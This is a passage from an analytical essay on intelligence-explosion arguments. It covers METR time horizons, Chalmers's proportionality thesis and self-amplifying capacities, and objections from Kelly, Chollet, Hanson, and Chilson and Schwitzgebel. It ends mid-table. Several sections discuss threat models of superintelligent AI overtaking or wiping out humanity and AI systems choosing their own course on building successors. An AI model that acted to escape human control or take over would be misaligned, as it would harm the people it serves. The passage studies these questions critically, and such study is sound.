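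Universal intelligence also has a ceiling. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter devised, and its score is finite because the rewards are limited. So no agent's universal intelligence can grow without bound, even if its progress on other measures is explosive. We could define a new measure as 1 divided by the gap between an agent's score and AIXI's, and that measure could go to infinity, but choosing it wouldn't change what any agent can do.

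The warning matters for one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the time horizon used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives the systems tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same ones. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. A system with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, but may itself take more or less time.

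Ord points out that this resembles mean time between failures. A simple model shows why. Suppose that a system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of a task:

| Success on one-hour tasks | Mean time between failures | Time horizon at 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 hours | 6.6 hours |
| 99% | 100 hours | 69 hours |
| 99.9% | 1,000 hours | 693 hours |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

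Raising the success rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one percentage point but multiplies the horizon by ten. That could be very valuable to someone who needs a long task done. But even an infinite horizon would show only that the system is perfectly reliable on tasks of the kind tested, however long they are. Ord notes that the system might still be poor at learning on the job, learning from few examples or creative work. Another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power.

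METR's tasks also go up to only about 16 hours of human time, and METR says that the current version can't estimate horizons beyond that. Ord's objection would apply even with an endless supply of longer tasks. He adds that he thinks singular growth requires the time taken by each round of AI development to shrink towards zero, and that a growing horizon seems unlikely to cause this because a horizon measures a duration, not a speed.

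Computational efficiency has a related weakness, because it could go to infinity while an AI system remained worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work. With unlimited effective computing power, the system could solve many problems, but perhaps not all. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer, and that performance may level off where no such check exists.

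### Which claims depend on the scale

Saying that one system is better than another requires only a ranking. Claims that progress is exponential, that it is accelerating, that returns are diminishing or that a gap is large need a cardinal scale, and whether they hold can change when we replace a measure with its logarithm. This includes the self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Singular growth depends less on the choice of scale. It stays singular when we switch between similar measures, but it can appear on an open-ended measure and not on one with a ceiling.

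Ord shows that no finite stretch of data can confirm or rule out singular growth without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth equation, because the answer depends on levels that nobody has observed. For example, suppose some measure grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date, even though the first few months might look like the start of singular growth. Ord still counts rising returns as some evidence for an explosion, but whether returns are rising can itself depend on the scale.

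The looser definition of an intelligence explosion, on which AI compresses years of progress into months, may not need a cardinal scale. Suppose people working without AI would take ten years to build a certain system, and with AI's help they build it in one. This compares two dates, so changing the scale used for intelligence doesn't affect it. It doesn't require a complete ranking either, since we could compare dates separately for programming, chemistry and translation, and find a different speed-up for each.

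We can't observe how long people would have taken on their own, however, so we have to estimate it, usually by extending a past trend. Suppose a measure rose from 100 to 200 in ten years of human research, and AI then takes it to 400 in one year. If we assume people would have kept adding 10 points a year, AI has done 20 years' work. If we assume they would have kept doubling the measure every ten years, it has done 10 years' work.

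## Chalmers's version with an unnamed capacity in place of intelligence

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the extra premises that Good's argument needed. He then concluded that nearly all of the argument would still hold for someone who doesn't believe in general intelligence. This second version replaces intelligence with an unnamed capacity, G. G has to amplify itself, and some other capacity that people care about has to increase with it.

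The first version assumes a measure that gives every system an intelligence value, and it defines three levels. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
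3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the exception "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed. Chalmers doesn't count everything that could prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be almost trivial.

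Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate closely. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

The second premise depends on an "extendible method", a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, since, in Chalmers's example, better sex doesn't produce cleverer babies. Simulating a brain isn't clearly extendible either, because a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks more promising, because if a learning algorithm produces a human-level system, its developers can probably improve the algorithm or train for longer. If a brain simulation came first, Chalmers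 expects that people could study it, modify it and run it on faster hardware, which would help them find an extendible method.

### The proportionality thesis

For the third premise, let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system must be more intelligent than its creator by at least δ. If every system can create the next, the series eventually reaches AI++.

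To support the claim that every system can create the next, Chalmers offers the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose people can build a system at most 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. That system is also a 10 per cent better designer, so it can build one at most 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and the same is true of each later system.

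Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. With a 10 per cent gain per generation, reaching AI++ takes 49 generations. He also lets readers restrict the thesis to one class of systems and a limited number of generations, so they don't have to believe it holds for all possible minds.

He calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument and lists several ways it could fail. Intelligence might have a ceiling, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish, so that a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. With those diminishing gains, intelligence would level off at about 1.21 times its starting level.

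Chalmers argues for the thesis fairly briefly. He expects gains of 10 per cent to lead to intellectual breakthroughs, and so to larger gains in the next generation. He adds that the relatively small difference between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person decided whether the result was a computer or nothing of importance. The example suggests that a small advantage in design ability can make a big difference to what someone designs. But the thesis is about how good the resulting systems are at design, and Turing's computer wasn't a better designer than Turing. Whether Turing's advantage was small also depends on the scale, as it did in Yudkowsky's comparison of the village idiot and Einstein.

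The thesis doesn't mention time, so Chalmers gets "soon after" from a further assumption, that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains. To show how much speed could matter, he imagines that each machine takes two years of subjective time to produce a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. Measured by an outside clock, the first generation takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. He accepts that physical limits would stop this at some point. If the machines never got faster, 49 generations would take 98 years.

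### Taking intelligence out

Chalmers restates the argument for readers who doubt that any single property deserves the name "intelligence". The restatement is also for readers who accept that one does in humans but doubt that the notion extends to machines, and for those who suspect that intelligence goes along with many other abilities in humans but would not do so in machines.

The new version needs some definitions:

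- A *parameter* is a function that assigns a positive real number to each cognitive system. It *measures* a capacity if one system gets a higher number than another exactly when it has more of that capacity.
- G *strictly tracks* H in a class of systems if, for any a and b in the class with G(a) > G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).
- G *loosely tracks* H in a class of systems if, for every number y, there is a number x such that every system in the class with G above x has H above y. Some systems in the class must actually have G above x.
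- G *tracks a capacity*, strictly or loosely, if it tracks some parameter that measures the capacity.
- G′(x) is the highest value of G that system x has the capacity to give to a system it creates.
- A system is *downstream* from x if x leads to it through a sequence of creations in which G always increases.
- G is *self-amplifying* relative to x if G′(x) > G(x), and G strictly tracks G′ in the systems downstream from x.

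"G++" and "H++" stand for systems in which G and H far exceed human levels. The argument has two premises:

1. Relative to us, G is a self-amplifying parameter.
2. Downstream from us, G loosely tracks the cognitive capacity H.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be G++ and H++.

Suppose the human value of G is 1 and people can create a system with a value of 1.1. Since that system's G is 1.1 times ours, its G′ is at least 1.1 times ours by strict tracking, so it can create a system with a value of at least 1.21. The same reasoning applies to every later system, so G eventually passes any given level, and by loose tracking H does too.

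### When H follows and when it doesn't

Suppose G rises by 10 per cent a generation, and compare three capacities that start at 1:

| Generation | G | H = √G | H = 1 + log₁₀ G | H = √G, stopping at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.61 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 50 | 117 | 10.8 | 3.07 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 117 | 5.14 | 1.50 |

G loosely tracks the first two, because either can reach any level if G is high enough. It doesn't loosely track the third, which never reaches 2, however high G gets. The third H stops rising in the ninth generation, while G continues to explode.

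However, loose tracking is a weak condition. The square-root H needs 97 generations to rise a hundredfold, and the logarithmic H needs 2,392. If a generation took a year, the second premise would still be true of the logarithmic H, but "within centuries" would not. Anyone arguing that H would explode in the everyday sense needs to say how closely it tracks G.

The definition of "measures" causes a different problem, because it requires only that a parameter put systems in the right order. Suppose H = 1.5 − 0.5/G, so that H always rises with G but never reaches 1.5. The parameter 1/(1.5 − H) puts systems in the same order, and it equals 2G, which rises without limit. Under the definitions as written, G then loosely tracks this capacity, though nobody would say the capacity explodes.

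*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter 2012), a commentary on Chalmers's paper, gives a similar example of a chess program whose score approaches that of perfect play. Rescaling could make the score go to infinity, as with universal intelligence, but Hutter doubts that this would be a real explosion. But he notes that a tiny advantage near the top might decide which agent survives or gains power, as split seconds decide races.

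Chalmers could reply with a condition he mentions in passing, that degrees of the parameter should correspond to degrees of the capacity "in some formal or intuitive sense". The argument needs this condition for G too. Without it, the design scores that never reach 28, which were a problem for Good's argument, would count as self-amplifying on the scale that makes them double at every step. In the first version of his argument, Chalmers excluded such cases by considering only measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence. He can't appeal to those intuitions in the second version. Someone who substitutes programming for G has to say what it means to be 10 per cent better at programming, and why that is the right measure.

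### What remains of the six claims

Chalmers's second version avoids treating intelligence as one-dimensional, which Davis objected to, but it still treats G that way. The first of the six claims, that one scale ranks all systems, now has to hold only for G, and in practice only for the systems in one line of descent. This is much easier to believe, but the same difficulty can arise within a narrower capacity. If one system writes better algorithms and another finds more bugs, ranking them by "programming ability" requires deciding how much each skill counts, as ranking them by "intelligence" did.

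The second claim, that distances on the scale mean something, matters as much as ever, because strict tracking compares ratios.

The argument does not need the third claim, that an improvement can raise the quantity as a unit. A successor's G has to be higher than its maker's, but the maker can achieve this in any way. A decathlon coach who raised an athlete's total score by improving one event at a time would satisfy the definition.

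Strict tracking combines the fourth and fifth claims. A system's level of G affects how good a successor it can create, and the returns don't diminish. If each generation takes the same time and raises G by the same percentage, G grows exponentially, as in the growth equation with p = 1. Singular growth would need something more, such as percentage gains that get larger or generations that get shorter.

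The sixth claim, that raising the quantity raises most other abilities, becomes a separate question about each H. Chalmers says people care about a possible explosion because they care about particular capacities, such as the capacities to do science, create weapons, take over the world and be happy. Most of these don't amplify themselves, so they will explode only if they increase along with something that does. He thinks this is more likely for science than for happiness.

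G can be linked to H indirectly, by correlating with the capacity to create systems that have H. A designer therefore doesn't have to be happy to create happy systems, just as Good's superhuman designer doesn't have to be a chemist. The happy systems could be the designer's direct successors or offshoots from the main line of successors.

Chalmers also gives a weaker condition, in which G and H amplify themselves jointly, meaning that high values of both lead to significantly higher values of each. For example, skill at writing code might improve the next system only when skill at planning experiments is also high, and vice versa. The two skills together might then raise both, even though neither raises itself alone. Chalmers mentions this possibility in only part of a sentence and doesn't work out how G and H would have to interact. If it holds up, the argument doesn't need a single quantity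 that raises itself, even a narrow one.

### Candidates for G

Chalmers mainly suggests programming ability as G and some specific reasoning ability as H. He thinks it reasonable to expect that people can create systems that program better than they do, and that those systems can do the same in turn. He also uses the more general term "design capacity", which is closer to what the definition requires, since a system might write excellent code without good ideas about what to write. In the original argument, intelligence is both G and H.

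Speed can count towards G, although Chalmers excludes it from intelligence by stipulation. Hutter shows that the two are hard to separate, because an agent usually makes better decisions when it has more time to think between events. He also doubts that intelligence would explode if computing resources stayed fixed, even with better algorithms, though he offers no calculation. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second as much as hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He puts it at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. If G is the ability to produce working designs within a given time, such a being has an enormous amount of G, whether or not we call the being more intelligent.

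Defeaters could prevent even a capacity that meets the definition from exploding. Chalmers sums up his analysis as self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation, where manifestation means that systems use the capacities they have. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational: people might decide against building AI+, or AI+ systems might see that creating successors is not in their interests.

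Chalmers also counts shortages of energy, money and other resources as defeaters, which makes the argument easier to defend but less useful as a forecast. If a designer knows how to build a better system but can't get enough computing power, the premises can be true without an explosion happening. Chalmers admits that the line between lacking a capacity and lacking the means to use it is blurry.

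### The commentators and Chalmers's reply

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to the paper. By Chalmers's count, about seven were wholeheartedly sceptical, but only three of those discussed his argument in detail.

One of the three, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a higher computational class, meaning one that can compute things no ordinary computer can. This would prevent G′ from ever exceeding G only if G is computational class. Chalmers replied that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could all belong to the same class, so there may be plenty of room for improvement within it. Programming ability, for example, could rise a long way without any machine leaving its class.

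The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, since each improvement must be at least δ. They do, but they don't guarantee that anyone can build the systems they describe. McDermott's point works better as a doubt about the proportionality thesis, and Chalmers accepts that someone could challenge the thesis that way.

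McDermott also said that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that extendibility matters only for the step from AI to AI+, where a small improvement is enough. After that step, he expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods. This reply also depends on the proportionality thesis, because the new methods have to keep producing large enough gains.

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), argued that intelligence cannot amplify itself in a closed system because it depends on rich interaction with the world through senses and movement. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies. Chalmers replied that an AI system can have a robot body and live among other intelligent systems, or can have a simulated environment. His reply answers the claim that an AI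 system must be a brain in a vat, but it doesn't settle how fast G could rise if each improvement required new experience of the world. A robot that thinks a thousand times faster than a person may still have to wait for a plant to grow.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. This reply works well for H, which people choose because they care about it. It is weaker for G, which needs to measure what helps to build better systems, and that may not be what people admire in one another.

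In a later debate between the two, *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, Chalmers described all the human minds that have ever existed as a tiny corner of the space of possible minds. This makes it unlikely that humans are at the top, but it is little evidence of how hard it would be to go beyond the human level.

The economist Robin Hanson thought Chalmers's conclusion too weak to matter, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that these processes would probably be too slow. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add only 90 points in 300 years. On his estimate, that might take people to the level of AI+, but not to AI++. He thought cultural development was more powerful, but saw little reason to expect it to produce AI++ within centuries either. Most of the speed therefore has to come from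 the feedback in G.

Chalmers expressed "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on it. Thorstad has since argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind the argument are undersupported. Chalmers tested the thesis with a parody that a teacher in one of his audiences had suggested. In the parody, a "superteacher" is someone we teach to teach better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

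Teachers can teach teaching, just as designers can design designers, yet few people expect a teaching explosion. Chalmers doubts that we could train the first superteacher. He also doubts that a teacher who is 10 per cent better would produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and he suspects that the limits of the brain would bring diminishing returns. A defender of the original argument can reply that a teacher has to work with the pupil's existing brain, while an AI designer can change the hardware and the learning algorithm as well as the lessons. That removes one cause of diminishing returns, but designers might still face others.

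## Objections that intelligence has many dimensions, and the replies

Hanson makes a similar parody in *The Betterness Explosion*, a 2011 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, where he compares a comprehensive theory of intelligence to a comprehensive theory of "betterness". If one theory explained how to make tea, cars, laws and anything else better, someone could use it to improve everything, including the theory itself, and a betterness explosion would follow. Few people expect this, because "better" sums up many unrelated facts, and what improves tea does nothing for cars. Hanson thinks "intelligence" may sum up many mental abilities in the same way. He allows that theories of betterness can exist but thinks they are "unlikely to add great power".

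This objection challenges claim 3, that an improvement can raise intelligence as a unit. Someone could accept a single score for intelligence, like a decathlon total, and still doubt that designers can improve everything it measures at once. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says he thinks an insect's intelligence lies largely in doing many small things robustly in complicated surroundings, even though AI researchers might say they can already reproduce its core functions. If human intelligence is like that, a designer may have to improve thousands of small things separately.

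One commenter on Hanson's post thought the comparison unfair because tea and cars share no mechanism that anyone could improve, and suggested that many kinds of intelligent behaviour might depend on the same few mechanisms. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) goes further and says that thinking of intelligence as one general thing has been the most fruitful approach to AI so far. The "bitter lesson" is computer scientist Rich Sutton's claim that general methods using more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise.

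More computing power does seem to improve many abilities at once, at least sometimes. But an AI system can't get more hardware just by thinking, so to improve many of its own abilities at once, it would need better algorithms with similarly broad effects.

Another commenter replied that developers don't need a general theory. Once something like a brain runs on a computer, they can add some neurons and see whether it solves mazes better, or copy the part that handles hearing and connect it to other data. This reply gives up the idea that one kind of change could improve every ability and relies on many small changes, which developers can test much faster than evolution could.

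*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he most often criticises, a "local" explosion in which a small team with one AI system finds a big innovation in software architecture and quickly pulls ahead. This scenario is less plausible if progress consists of thousands of small improvements, because a small team is unlikely to find most of them. A whole industry using AI to look for them could still speed up a great deal.

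### Minds that don't form a line

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly says that people imagine intelligence as something like loudness, with small animals at the quiet end and geniuses at the loud end. He asks how we would rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. No known measure ranks them. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which people can't, but it is worse than people at many other things. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. His view contradicts claim 1, that one scale ranks all systems.

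Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but denies that Kelly's conclusion follows. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's writer at all of these, so he can compare himself with them without deciding how much each skill counts. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine relies on the same kind of comparison. A reader replied that we know the component skills of centre field much better than those of intelligence. It would therefore be hard to show that a machine is ahead in everything, though it could still be far ahead in every skill that anyone had thought to test.

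Kelly also argues that no machine will be ahead in everything, because engineers face trade-offs. A Swiss Army knife does many jobs, none of them very well. But trade-offs don't prevent a new design from being better than an old one in every respect. Modern cars are faster, safer and more economical than cars from 1920, although their engineers still had to trade speed against fuel economy. Kelly would need to show that the human brain is close to the best possible design, but he only asks why it couldn't be.

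He adds that machines as a class already beat people at every physical feat, although no single machine does. People could likewise fall behind a collection of specialized machines, even if no single machine surpassed them at everything.

Kelly says there is no evidence that intelligence is growing exponentially, however we measure it. In chess, at least, whether growth is exponential depends on the measure, since the Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. When Kelly asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil answered that AI rises by levels, and that each further level takes exponentially more computation and complexity. Kelly calls this almost the opposite of an explosion. He may be right, but only if each level adds the same amount of what matters, and neither he nor Kurzweil gives a reason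 to think it does.

Kelly expects many new kinds of mind, like the burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian period, rather than runaway growth. He lists about two dozen possibilities, including a mind that can imagine a greater mind but can't make it, and a mind that can make a greater mind, which can make a still greater one, and so on. He therefore counts recursive self-improvement as possible, even though he thinks intelligence has many dimensions and that each has a limit. He may be right that it is unlikely, but we can't infer how unlikely from the number of dimensions.

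### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make a more careful case against claim 1 in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It is more general if it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are a great many of both, and no correct way to list and weigh them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that someone could build a formula that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, about equally plausible formula would give a very different result.

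Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange". A strange intelligence is far better than people at some things and far worse at others, and it may combine real insight with errors that few people would make. The idea builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's "savant systems". Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such systems are much more likely than a machine that outperforms people at virtually everything. They also don't expect AI to pass through a roughly human stage as it develops.

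They also argue that intelligence can't be what grows exponentially in an intelligence explosion unless we can put intelligences in order. This is correct, and exponential growth also needs a cardinal scale. Anyone who writes an equation for the growth of intelligence as a whole has to answer this objection.

Astral Codex Ten replies that the argument only needs intelligence to exist in the normal fuzzy way that other concepts do. A fuzzy concept is enough for many comparisons. One person can be clearly healthier than another, although doctors have no single number for health. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. But a growth equation needs a more precise quantity. If someone said that health increases in proportion to its own level, we couldn't evaluate the claim without knowing what units they were using.

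A strange intelligence could also be superhuman at AI research. Nothing in the nonlinear model prevents such a system from building a better AI researcher than itself, even if it makes silly mistakes elsewhere. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against inferring too much from such mistakes. An image classifier might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle and still be very good at classifying images, just as people are intelligent even though optical illusions fool them.

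Their view is a stronger objection to claim 6, that raising intelligence raises most other abilities. If success at one kind of task is a poor predictor of success at others, a system could become extraordinarily good at AI research without becoming good at, say, persuasion.

### Can a brain explode alone?

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, a culture and tools, so improving only the brain would achieve little, just as a factory can't raise its output by speeding up only the conveyor belt. This is mainly an objection to claim 4, because it implies that a machine's own intelligence would not set the speed at which that intelligence increases. Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists, which affects claims 1 and 6. Yudkowsky replied point by point in MIRI's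 *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. He inferred that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. Yudkowsky answered that this average gives equal weight to worlds without patterns. Under that weighting, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row is no more likely to land heads again than tails. The real world has patterns, and some methods can find more kinds of pattern than others.

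He illustrates this with ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. One predictor always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the fixed predictor is exactly right, but Laplace's rule soon comes close, giving 72.8 per cent after 146 heads in 200 flips. If the coin lands heads only 7 per cent of the time, the fixed predictor stays at 73 per cent, while Laplace's rule gives 7.4 per cent after 14 heads in 200 flips. A person can go further and notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, whereas Laplace's rule would only approach a one-third probability of heads.

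So one method can meaningfully be called more general than another. The online reference article *general intelligence* describes humans as more general than chimpanzees, and it treats this kind of generality as separate from IQ and from the general factor that psychologists infer from test scores. But Yudkowsky claims only an informal ordering that works for large gaps. The fixed predictor still does slightly better on its own coin, and the example doesn't show how generality could increase itself.

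Chollet thought that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, because human intelligence is specialised in being human. Yudkowsky replied that people drive cars, fly aeroplanes and have walked on the Moon, although evolution prepared them for none of this. He thought that people could probably learn to control an octopus-like robot from a console, and might even train software to control it.

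The objection that intelligence depends on culture is harder to answer. Chollet pointed out that children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the board game Go, whose human masters learn from other players and a vast store of past games. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. He saw no strong reason why a more general system couldn't overtake human science in the same way.

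One possible reason is that Go has exact rules and a definite winner, so a program can play any number of practice games and check whether it won each one. A medical researcher has to wait to see whether patients get better. AI research falls in between, since a computer can test whether a new algorithm learns faster, but large tests take a lot of computing power.

Chollet also argued that if brains mattered most, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems that everyone else found impossible and take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that the differences between human brains are small. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. It can't have had much new machinery either, because complex machinery has to be nearly universal in a species. If a complex ability needed ten genetic parts and half the population carried each one, only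 about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for evolution to build on. We can't infer the limits of machines from human geniuses, just as we can't infer that people are unable to build a rocket because the cleverest chimpanzee can't.

This is a good reply to Chollet, but it only removes evidence against an explosion. Yudkowsky says he is judging Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an explosion.

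Chollet came closest to addressing the feedback itself when he said that no individual can build an AI more intelligent than themselves. He argued that civilisation builds AI, and that a superhuman AI would be one more contributor to that slow, collective process. Yudkowsky replied that large groups of people work together inefficiently because speech is slow. For example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online under the guidance of four chess masters.

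Kasparov's win is weak evidence about research, though, because a chess move is hard to divide among thousands of people, whereas different teams can run different AI experiments at the same time. Yudkowsky's better point is that an AI system needn't resemble one person. It could be larger and faster, or consist of a hundred cooperating agents. Chollet's objection works against a machine that does the work of one engineer, but is much weaker against one that does the work of a whole field.

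Finally, Chollet said that science has progressed linearly even though better tools keep helping scientists make better tools. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science and blamed bureaucracy for its pace, but pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially. This part of the dispute is mostly about diminishing returns, not the number of dimensions. Chollet's claim about linear progress also fits badly with the rest of his case, because if problem-solving ability makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, civilisation has no overall ability that could grow linearly.

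### Intelligence and techne

In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a wider ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. Human intelligence has hardly changed over historical time, but techne has improved enormously. People also differ more in techne than in intelligence, so a machine could pass the people with the least techne long before it passed those with the most. Jebari and Lundborg therefore expect machines to overtake people slowly.

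Like Chollet's objection, this one targets claim 4. Building AI systems takes techne, so techne is what would have to feed back, and a cleverer machine without tools or knowledge might not get far. But human techne grows slowly partly because every child has to start learning from nothing. Yudkowsky made this point about human science, and added that knowledge held in software can be copied. A new AI system could begin with all the tools and knowledge of the previous one, but it would still have to make further discoveries, some of which might take a long time.

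### Improving several skills at once

The forum essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book: an assortment of skills, a single quantity, and skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. It then assesses how likely Bostrom's conclusions are under each. If intelligence is an assortment of skills, a superintelligent machine would very likely be good at hacking, persuasion and research, but rapid growth is "highly unlikely". If it is a single quantity, rapid growth is likely, but the machine is not likely to have that broad set of powers. So no one meaning supports both claim 3 and claim 6.

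One reader commented under the essay that the single quantity is a "red herring", because an AI could make self-reinforcing progress on several variables at once. By extension, a machine that is better than people at every cognitive task is also better at improving each skill, so it could improve its skills one after another, including its skill at making improvements.

A possible objection is that being good at something often doesn't help anyone improve it. A chess champion may be no better than other people at writing chess programs. But a skill doesn't have to improve itself if it improves a second skill that in turn improves the first.

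Suppose AI research needs only two skills, coding and experiment planning. In each round, a system's coding score rises by 10 per cent of its current planning score, and its planning score rises by 40 per cent of its current coding score. Neither skill directly raises its own score.

| Round | Coding | Planning | 2 × coding + planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 3.60 |
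| 2 | 1.24 | 1.84 | 4.32 |
| 10 | 4.67 | 9.23 | 18.6 |

Both skills keep growing, and the total in the last column grows by exactly 20 per cent every round. That total is a single quantity whose size determines how fast it grows, even though we began with two skills and no measure of intelligence.

Coding counts double in this total because a point of coding adds twice as much to later growth as a point of planning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel may well be right that no weighting captures intelligence in general, but predicting this feedback doesn't require one that does. These weights would be useless for other purposes, such as deciding which system gives better medical advice.

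The example assumes that each skill has a meaningful scale, that one skill has fixed effects on another, and that improving coding does not harm planning. The essay raises the concern that a machine would have to improve many abilities in the right balance. In the example, the skills reach a balance on their own, with planning settling at about twice the coding score, but that might not happen if they interfered with each other. The example also does not support claim 6, because persuasion is outside the feedback and could stay the same.

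### Conceding the point

Some of the people most worried about superintelligence now agree with the critics about claim 1. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. A page on its website, *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, answers "No" and gives Davis's review of Bostrom as an example of the criticism. The page also grants that more hardware won't always produce a smarter system, that greater intelligence won't always bring greater power, and that capabilities can reach bottlenecks and plateaus.

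The website argues that these objections don't show that people are safe from AI. Animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet people are far more capable than chimpanzees. AI lacks some of the limitations of biological brains, so there is no reason to expect progress to stop near the human level, and a similar gap could open between AI and people.

This works as an argument about superintelligence. It doesn't require machines to be better than people at everything, since squirrels remember acorns better than people do but have no power over people as a result. An advantage in enough of the abilities that matter would be sufficient.

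We can learn less about speed from the comparison with chimpanzees. Ten thousand years ago, as Chollet noted, even the most gifted person could not read or write and had little accumulated knowledge to learn from. Human brains made rockets possible, but people first had to accumulate knowledge and tools over a very long time. An AI system would start with much of that knowledge written down, so it might not need as long, but we can't infer from the comparison how much time it would save.

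The comparison also lacks the feedback that an intelligence explosion needs. Evolution, not chimpanzee design, produced the gap between chimpanzees and people over millions of years, and the gap would be just as large if no animal had ever used its intelligence to improve a brain. The website says that a gap could open if researchers and engineers keep racing to build more capable AI, which could happen even if people did all the research. So the authors can give up the single scale and keep their warning about superintelligence. If they also want to predict an intelligence explosion, they need a separate argument that AI systems will speed up their own improvement.

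## Evidence for a general factor in the abilities of AI systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to have uneven abilities compared with people. Their strengths and weaknesses could still be similar from one system to the next, and on most tests so far they are. A language model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at programming and reading too. Researchers summarise this pattern with a general factor, a statistical variable that accounts for much of the shared variation in scores across tests.

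A strong general factor would give defenders of claim 1 (that one scale ranks all systems) a reason to prefer some weightings of abilities to others. It might also support claim 3 (that an improvement can raise intelligence as a unit), but only if the factor corresponds to something developers can change.

### How factor analysis works

Suppose five models take three tests, with these percentage scores:

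| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 50 | 120 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 30 | 120 |
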